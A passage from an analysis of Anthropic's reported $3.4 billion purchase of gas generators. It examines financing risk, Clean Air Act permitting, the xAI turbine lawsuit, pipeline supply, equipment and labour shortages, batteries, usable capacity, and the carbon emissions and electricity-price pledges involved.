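The generators' $3.4 billion cost was small relative to the money Anthropic had, so the objection that it should have spent the sum on chips or research and left the generators to a company with cheaper financing is weak. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the generators cost 2.6 percent of that. Anthropic (2026) then announced on November 20 that it had completed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The shares sold for about $93.5 billion, though some of the money may have gone to existing shareholders.

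The objection would be stronger if Anthropic tried to own most of its power. At $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, power plants for 10 gigawatts would cost $50 billion. Anthropic also has $70.7 billion of other bills due within a year, so not all of its cash is spare.

A fall in demand is a bigger worry. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has made fixed commitments for years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a company with too little compute could lose customers to competitors, and one with too much might not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. If growth fell below that, some of the generators could sit idle.

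Owning generators might still cost less in a downturn than a long contract would. An idle generator burns no gas, and its owner can sell it. A customer with a 20-year take-or-pay contract has to keep paying, even though the chips meant to use the power may be on five-year leases. Holbrook and colleagues report that a secondary market for turbines is starting to form because some projects with firm orders have failed. Anthropic could sell its generators in that market, but it might take heavy losses in a downturn, as many turbine owners did after 2000.

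The strongest objection is that Anthropic has no known experience running power plants. Even its first dedicated data center has an outside operator. An off-grid plant has to match the data center's demand every second and keep enough spare generators ready to cover breakdowns. Some developers plan for such plants to supply power 99 percent of the time, which allows about 88 hours of outages a year, and others plan for 99.9 percent, which allows about 9. A supplier that had guaranteed its reliability would have to compensate Anthropic for falling short. If Anthropic owns the plant, it bears the loss itself unless its operator has agreed to share it.

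Anthropic can hire an operator, such as a power company or a Caterpillar dealer, but it will need people who know enough to choose one and check its work. It could avoid much of this problem by passing the generators to an experienced data center partner, but it would give up some control over where they go and who uses them.

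## What the generators need before they can supply power

Anthropic's generators can't produce electricity until they have a site, an air permit and a supply of gas. They also need transformers, switchgear, installation crews and, at an AI data center, probably batteries. The site was unknown when the *Financial Times* reported the deal, and no later report appears to have named one.

The site matters most because a regulator issues an air permit for specific machines at a specific location, and a pipeline company needs to know where its line will end. If Anthropic has no site ready, the first machines will go into storage.

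Anthropic may well have chosen a site privately. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of Anthropic's electricity supply, estimates that about 2.5 gigawatts of the company's contracted power will come from on-site gas. The Texas campus with more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation and the 470-megawatt ERock order could account for about 2 gigawatts of that, leaving too little to include another 1.7 gigawatts. OnePWR's generators are therefore either not included in the estimate or among the machines already planned for Texas.

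Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* mentions that Anthropic is investing $50 billion in its own data centers in Texas and New York. New York looks like a harder place than Texas for a large gas plant. In February, state senators there proposed a temporary halt to new data center permits, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### Air permits

Gas engines and turbines emit carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. Under the US Clean Air Act, the permits a plant needs depend mainly on its potential to emit, meaning the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full power all year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the main rules, and states usually issue the permits. The table shows the federal rules as Holbrook and colleagues described them in September 2026, with amounts in US tons (2,000 pounds). More than one row can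 apply to the same plant.

| Route | When it applies | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Portable engine exemption | A portable piston engine stays on a site for less than 12 months | No permit as a stationary source |
| Minor-source permit | Emissions stay below every major-source limit | A state or county construction permit, with at least 30 days of public comment |
| Major-source review | 250 tons a year of any pollutant (100 tons for a combined-cycle plant) | Best available pollution controls, air-quality modeling and public comment |
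| Review in an area with polluted air | 100 tons a year, falling to as little as 10 in the worst ozone areas | The strictest controls, plus payment for larger emission cuts elsewhere in the area |
| Operating permit | 100 tons a year | A five-year permit that the owner applies for within 12 months of starting up |

Running all 1.7 gigawatts at one site would produce emissions far above the 250-ton limit. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour for equipment with pollution controls. At that rate, 259 megawatts of generators would emit 250 tons a year, and 1,700 megawatts would emit about 1,640. Anthropic would have to divide the machines among at least seven sites to keep each site under the limit. In Dallas and Houston, where the limit is 25 tons, ten of the larger Caterpillar engines would nearly reach it.

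States can be stricter. Texas requires pollution controls at every new facility, whatever its size, and Virginia requires a permit for anything that emits more than 40 tons of NOx.

The law gives regulators a year to decide on a complete major-source application, but nobody publishes national figures on how long they take. The applicant also needs time for modeling and usually has to supply a year of air monitoring data. The applicant generally can't start building the plant until it has the permit. If Anthropic began this process from scratch in September 2026, the plant probably couldn't run before 2028, even if the generators arrived earlier.

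Some developers try to avoid the major-source review by accepting a legal cap on how much a plant runs. The developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico tried this in November 2025, applying for two gas plants that would each emit just under 250 tons a year. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, and the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. State regulators said they couldn't practically enforce a cap so close to the limit, so the developer lowered both plants' caps to 245.

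It still faced 7,155 public comments and a hearing. In April 2026 it withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without a flame and emit much less NOx. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit process for the new design too. Changing technology would be harder for Anthropic, which has already committed to buying engines or turbines.

Turbines must also meet an additional federal rule. In January 2026 the EPA set a NOx limit of 5 parts per million for new large turbines that run most of the time, but this limit probably doesn't cover Solar's machines. Earlier federal rules counted a turbine as large if it burned more than 850 million British thermal units (Btu) an hour, and Solar's biggest model burns less than half of that. Meeting the limit requires selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia and a catalyst turn NOx in the exhaust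 into nitrogen and water. A state could still require this equipment on Solar's turbines as the best available control.

### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

Another way to start sooner is to run generators before the permanent permit arrives. xAI did this for its Colossus 2 data center, and the decision to allow it is now in dispute in federal court.

The data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so Mississippi regulators were responsible for the air permit. They treated xAI's trailer-mounted turbines as temporary equipment and let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines.

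Stan mentions a lawsuit over turbines at xAI's "Memphis site", which is probably the same case. Stan links to a story whose web address refers to the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and the denial of a motion to dismiss. If the judge did deny the motion, the claims could go forward, but that requires much less than proving that xAI broke the law.

The dispute is largely about whether a turbine on a trailer counts as a stationary source of pollution. Holbrook and colleagues say the federal exemption for portable equipment covers only piston engines. Any turbine that burns at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 1 megawatt, has to meet a federal emission standard. The EPA confirmed this in its January 2026 rule. Mississippi relied on a state exemption instead.

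Even if a state allows a plant to run, private groups can sue over violations of the federal Clean Air Act. A court can order the plant to stop and impose penalties of more than $100,000 a day for each violation. For one violation, that comes to about $37 million a year, which is very little compared with the value of a gigawatt of AI computing. An order to shut down would hurt far more, because Anthropic would still owe rent on a data center and chips it couldn't use.

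If Anthropic is getting turbines, copying xAI would therefore be risky. Piston engines on trailers could qualify for the federal exemption, but only for a year, and replacing an engine with another that does the same job doesn't restart that year. Still, xAI got electricity while it waited for its permit, and neither Stan nor Holbrook and colleagues report that a court has stopped the turbines.

### Gas supply and fuel costs

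The United States produces plenty of natural gas, but a power plant needs a pipeline that can deliver it. The developer of the Nexus Hubbard data center campus has a contract for 150 million cubic feet a day. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that this is enough to run about 750 megawatts of piston engines. At the same rate, running all of Anthropic's generators at once would take 340 million cubic feet a day.

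Anthropic would want a firm contract, in which the pipeline company reserves space for a set amount of gas each day. Interruptible service costs less, but the pipeline company can cut it back when the line is busy, often in cold weather, when homes and other power plants need gas too. An off-grid data center might also need a second pipeline or stored fuel in case the first line fails.

Even a short new pipeline can take longer than the power plant:

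- In Louisiana, a 13.2-mile line that will supply new power plants for the local utility should take 19 months from the federal application to the start of service.
- In New Mexico, the pipeline for Project Jupiter was due in August 2026, but the date passed without an approved route. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May.
- In Texas, a developer can build its own line within the state under the authority of the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas there. One developer has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. A private line has no power to force landowners to sell access, so one refusal can mean a new route.

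Trucks can bring compressed gas to a site in the meantime. A large trailer holds roughly half a million cubic feet, so supplying the whole fleet would take almost 700 deliveries a day. Trucks are practical only for starting up a small part of the fleet.

Anthropic warned investors about these problems in a section of its S-1 titled "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints", according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). The trade publication thinks Anthropic is more worried about pipeline capacity than about the gas itself. Latitude Media points out that Anthropic will be competing for both at a time when the war with Iran and the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz have increased demand for US gas exports.

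Contracts at some planned data centers pass fuel costs on to Anthropic, but EconoTimes notes that the filing doesn't connect them to OnePWR. Their terms also don't fit the reported deal very well, because a plant owner passes fuel costs on to a customer, whereas Anthropic would buy the gas itself if it owned and ran the generators. Anthropic would be exposed to gas prices in either case.

### Electrical equipment and crews

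Generators connect to a data center through switchgear, a set of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers that can isolate a fault. Transformers change the voltage to suit the cables and the building. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is becoming a bigger constraint than the generators, partly because data centers use much of the same equipment inside. In February, OnePWR had enough in stock for only about 400 megawatts. Unless OnePWR had ordered more, Anthropic may still need equipment for the other 1.3 gigawatts.

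Labor is also short. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that US data center construction will be short 288,000 workers in 2027. Electricians account for about 30 percent of the labor hours on a site. A piston-engine plant doesn't need boilermakers, who are scarce, but it needs electricians and millwrights (who install and align heavy machinery), so it competes for workers with the data center next door. Building the electrical and mechanical parts in a factory can cut on-site work by about 63 percent, which could save Anthropic time if OnePWR's designs allow it.

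Once the plant is running, it needs mechanics. Caterpillar gives 20,000 running hours as an example of when an engine needs a top-end overhaul, which covers the cylinder heads and valves. If Anthropic had 667 engines and ran 85 percent of them at a time, each would reach 20,000 hours in about 2.7 years, and mechanics would have to overhaul nearly five engines a week on average.

Latitude Media reports that data center developers without maintenance teams are calling power companies for help with broken turbines. At a Vantage data center in Virginia, the on-site gas plant failed this summer, and the site ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours. Neighbors complained about noise and air pollution. Anthropic's plants won't necessarily fail, but the choice of operator matters more for them than it would for an ordinary backup system.

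### Batteries and sudden changes in demand

During AI training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, so a data center's electricity use can jump or fall in a fraction of a second. At xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, demand moved by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. These swings twist the shaft between a turbine and its generator back and forth, which wears it out.

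Turbines at xAI's Memphis campus have cracked, according to a Bloomberg report that Latitude Media cites. xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries in the first phase of the site to absorb swings in power demand. A battery can charge when demand suddenly drops and discharge when it rises, which keeps the load on the generators steadier.

Batteries also help limit emissions. The low-emission burners in modern turbines work properly only above about half of full power, or 35 percent with upgrades. If demand falls below that level, NOx and carbon monoxide emissions rise sharply, and the plant could violate its permit.

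Liberty Energy, a power supplier, says its data center clients install batteries with, on average, half the power capacity of their gas generators. At that ratio, Anthropic would install 850 megawatts of batteries alongside its 1.7 gigawatts of generators. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the $3.4 billion includes batteries. Anthropic might need fewer if the site has a grid connection, or if it mainly runs finished models for customers, since power demand from that work usually changes more gradually.

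An off-grid plant also has to do two jobs the grid normally does. It needs enough spinning mass to keep the frequency of the current steady, and it has to deliver a large surge of current during a short circuit so the breakers open. Engines and turbines are good at both jobs and batteries aren't, which is one reason developers add batteries to gas plants more often than they build off-grid sites without gas.

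### How much of the 1.7 gigawatts is usable

The generators' nameplate capacity overstates how much computing they can support. The example below uses the G3520K engine and the Titan 350 turbine. Its percentages are illustrative because neither the generator model nor the site is public.

| Power left after each step | 667 piston engines | 45 gas turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 1,700 MW | 1,700 MW |
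| Spares and maintenance (15% of the engines, or 6 turbines) | 1,445 MW | 1,473 MW |
| Hot weather (3% loss for engines, 12% for turbines) | 1,402 MW | 1,297 MW |
| The plant's own use and electrical losses (2%) | 1,374 MW | 1,271 MW |
| Cooling and other building needs (1 watt for every 5 used by computers) | 1,145 MW | 1,059 MW |

Both results are close to the 1.1 gigawatts implied by OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County. On a hot day, about 33 percent of the engines' nameplate capacity, or 38 percent of the turbines', does not reach the chips.

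Dividing the machines among several sites would further reduce the power available for computing, because each site needs its own spares. If Anthropic put nine turbines at each of five sites and kept two spare at each, it would have ten spares instead of six, and only about 950 megawatts for computing. With a grid connection as backup, Anthropic could keep fewer generators idle. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93 percent.

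### Annual gas use and carbon dioxide

A plant's carbon dioxide emissions are its capacity, multiplied by the hours in a year, its average load, the gas it burns per kilowatt-hour and the carbon dioxide from each unit of gas. The Nexus Hubbard figures imply 8.33 cubic feet of gas per kilowatt-hour. The EPA's standard factor for natural gas is about 0.0544 kilograms of carbon dioxide per cubic foot. At an average load of 80 percent, the calculation is:

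1,700,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.80 × 8.33 cubic feet × 0.0544 kg = 5.4 billion kg, or 5.4 million metric tons

An average of 80 percent is close to the most the engines in the previous example could sustain, since spares and hot weather leave only 82 percent of nameplate capacity. An average of 65 percent is probably more realistic.

| Per year | 65% average load | 80% average load |
|---|---|---|
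| Electricity | 9.7 billion kWh | 11.9 billion kWh |
| Gas | 81 billion cubic feet | 99 billion cubic feet |
| Carbon dioxide | 4.4 million metric tons | 5.4 million metric tons |
| Fuel cost at $4 per million Btu | About $330 million | About $410 million |

If the machines are turbines, gas use and emissions would be roughly 15 to 25 percent higher. The totals also leave out methane, a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines and passes unburned through piston engines in small amounts.

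If the price of gas rose by $1 per million Btu, Anthropic would pay between $80 million and $100 million more a year. It could manage that, with revenue of $17.0 billion in a single quarter. Running out of pipeline capacity would cost it much more.

Better Data Center Project estimates that powering Anthropic's contracted sites could cause 32 million metric tons of emissions in 2028, with a range of 17 to 38 million. The generators alone would emit about a seventh to a sixth of the 32 million tons. They would produce around 1,000 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, about 30 percent more than the US grid average of 767.

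The grid average may be the wrong comparison, however. Better Data Center Project assumes that when a new data center connects to the grid, existing gas and coal plants run more to supply it, because wind and solar farms already produce as much as they can. On that basis, it estimates emissions from Anthropic's power as a whole at 1,033 to 1,076 pounds per megawatt-hour, slightly more than the generators'. Connecting to the grid would therefore do little for the climate in the next few years unless Anthropic also paid for new clean power. The grid could become cleaner over a longer period, while the generators would burn gas for as long as Anthropic used them.

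Carbon capture could reduce these emissions, but no published report links OnePWR's carbon storage plan with Vero3 to the generators that Anthropic took over. Capturing 90 percent of the carbon dioxide at the higher load would mean burying almost 5 million metric tons a year. The capture equipment would also use some of the plant's energy, leaving less for computing.

### Climate criticism and the promise on electricity prices

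*The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, 2026) criticized Anthropic in *TIME* on the day the company completed its share sale. According to the article's summary, Anthropic is relying on gas for its data centers but "isn't talking much about the climate implications".

The S-1 supports this, although it briefly mentions solar, wind, batteries, nuclear and geothermal power. In it, Anthropic warns that clean energy "may not be available in the quantities or on the timelines we require", as quoted by Latitude Media. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power to its energy mix. But as of November 2026, Better Data Center Project had found no direct commitment to renewable energy in the United States, only projects in Norway and Canada.

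Anthropic has been much more specific about electricity bills. In February it promised to cover the price increases that its data centers cause for US consumers. It said it would pay for grid upgrades. Where new generation isn't yet running, it said it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover that amount. It also promised to cut its power use when demand on the grid is highest. These commitments apply to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own work. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices.

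OnePWR's generators could help Anthropic keep this promise. An off-grid plant needs no grid upgrades and takes no electricity from other customers. Anthropic promised new generation without specifying what kind, so gas counts as much as solar.

The pledge has no target for carbon emissions and doesn't cover gas prices. Its section on environmental impacts covers only water-efficient cooling. A plant that burns 270 million cubic feet of gas a day would use about a quarter of 1 percent of US production, too little to affect national prices much. But in a region with crowded pipelines, it could raise the cost of heating homes and running other gas-fired power plants. Some of that could show up in electricity bills, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would attribute the increase to its data centers.
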